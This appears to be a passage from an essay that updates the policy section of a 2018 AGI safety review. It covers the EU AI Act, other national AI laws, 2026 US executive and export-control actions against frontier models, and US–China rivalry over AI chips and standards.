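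The review does not mention Australia, although all three authors worked in Canberra. Australia's federal budget of 8 May 2018 set aside A$29.9 million over four years for AI, including support for research and a national ethics framework. This fits the two-part pattern, but the budget came only two weeks before the date on the arXiv paper.

Policy has since moved beyond that pattern. The EU AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which it defines partly by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. This is close to the review's definition of AGI, without the comparison to human intelligence. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. These duties began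 in August 2025. Under a code of practice that helps companies comply, the risks they must assess include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, which is the danger that most of the review is about.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also sets safety duties for systems trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Japan's 2025 law stays closer to the pattern of 2018. It promotes research and use, puts a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, and relies on guidance and imposes no fines. In 2023 the UK created what is now called the AI Security Institute to test the most advanced models.

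### American control over model releases

The United States has gone furthest in intervening against particular models, without passing a new law. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump directed agencies, by executive order, to design a voluntary framework for reviewing such models before release. As Frazier describes it, a developer could ask the government whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" and could give officials early access. The order stated that nothing in the section on the framework authorised mandatory licensing.

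Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. It also cites an official quoted by Axios, who said the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Access returned on 1 July.

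While those models were still offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June as a limited preview, at the government's request, and waited for what Axios called a "green light" before releasing it widely. Adam Conner recounts these events in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Center is a progressive think tank, but the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) reached much the same conclusion, calling the arrangement a licensing system in disguise.

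The administration disputes this. In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026), a White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases. The framework does ask companies to submit models voluntarily, and export controls removed only one company's models. But a developer that has watched the government shut down a rival's product has good reason to treat a request as an order. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky.

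The word "licensing" is partly misleading here, because a licensing law would normally publish its criteria and let applicants appeal against a refusal. The administration completed its framework in early August but did not publish it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Anthropic said it had tested its model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. The Cato Institute points out that the government then justified the export controls with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation. Four days before the shutdown, Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, had warned that the June order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

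Conner accepts that a government may need to stop a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects to a president doing this alone and in secret, because a president could favour a political ally or a company in which the president's family had invested. He wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review.

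It is debatable whether the American framework counts as policy on AGI. Ramkumar reported that it covers only American models that have leading ability in cybersecurity and hacking and that the public cannot download. It would not cover a model that was good at resisting human control but mediocre at hacking. The EU's rules are a clearer counterexample to the 2018 statement, because they apply to general-purpose models as such and their code of practice lists loss of control as a risk. The laws rarely use the term AGI, but lawmakers can name particular capabilities instead, as Schuett advised for the term AI.

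### Rivalry between states

Everitt and colleagues saw plenty of cooperation among universities and companies but a "negative dynamic" between states. They cite growing talk of an AI arms race, the kind of framing Baum had advised against. Their main example is Vladimir Putin's remark in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the leader in the world", or, in other, stronger translations, "the ruler of the world". Putin was speaking to students, and added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge. Everitt and colleagues omit these remarks, which makes the speech look more uniformly hostile than it was.

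China's plan of July 2017 was better evidence of rivalry, because it set national targets. The review reports the plan's aims of creating a safer and more convenient society and leading the world in AI technology by 2030, but omits its goals for AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessment. China has acted on these goals, and since 2023 companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The assessment is largely about political content, but it gave China a form of control over releases three years before the American one.

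The review says that the Obama administration had begun work on a federal framework for AI and that the Trump administration abandoned it to focus mainly on military spending on AI and cybersecurity. "Abandoned" was too strong, because on 10 May 2018 the White House met companies and announced a committee to coordinate federal AI research. In February 2019 Trump also signed an order on AI that covered research, technical standards, training and guidance for regulators.

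The rivalry has since moved into trade law. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Trump loosened the policy in December 2025 by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a share of the revenue. In November 2026, a new rule took effect against Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad.

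In October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on AI technologies. They would keep Chinese technology in the country, rather than deny a rival something it needs as the American chip rules do. Export controls can also affect a country's own companies. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the bureau that shut down Fable 5 also enforces the chip controls on China.

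The policy section ends with the thought that the organisations it lists "will have to work hard to moderate" the rivalry between states, but it doesn't explain how they might do so.

Standards work and scientific meetings have had some success in keeping the United States and China talking about AI. The ISO and IEC committee on AI held its first full meeting in Beijing in April 2018. An American body provides its secretariat, and both countries help write its standards. Chinese and Western scientists have also met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval.

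Governments have also taken up the risks of advanced AI, which such groups had worked on for years. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which the review names, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That November, at Bletchley Park in England, the United States and China both signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. It is hard to know how much the letter influenced governments, because the release of ChatGPT had already made AI a political issue. The declaration was not binding, and the chip controls stayed in place.

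Other organisations on the review's list have been less able or less willing to help. Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. Baidu, the Partnership on AI's first Chinese member, left in 2020. AI companies also have an interest in the US rivalry with China. In March 2025 OpenAI used competition with China to argue for federal protection from state AI laws, and Anthropic urged the US government to tighten its export controls on chips.

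The IEEE, a professional society based in the United States, has to obey US law. In May 2019, after the US government put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist, the IEEE barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. Chinese researchers protested, and the IEEE lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified that the rules did not require it.
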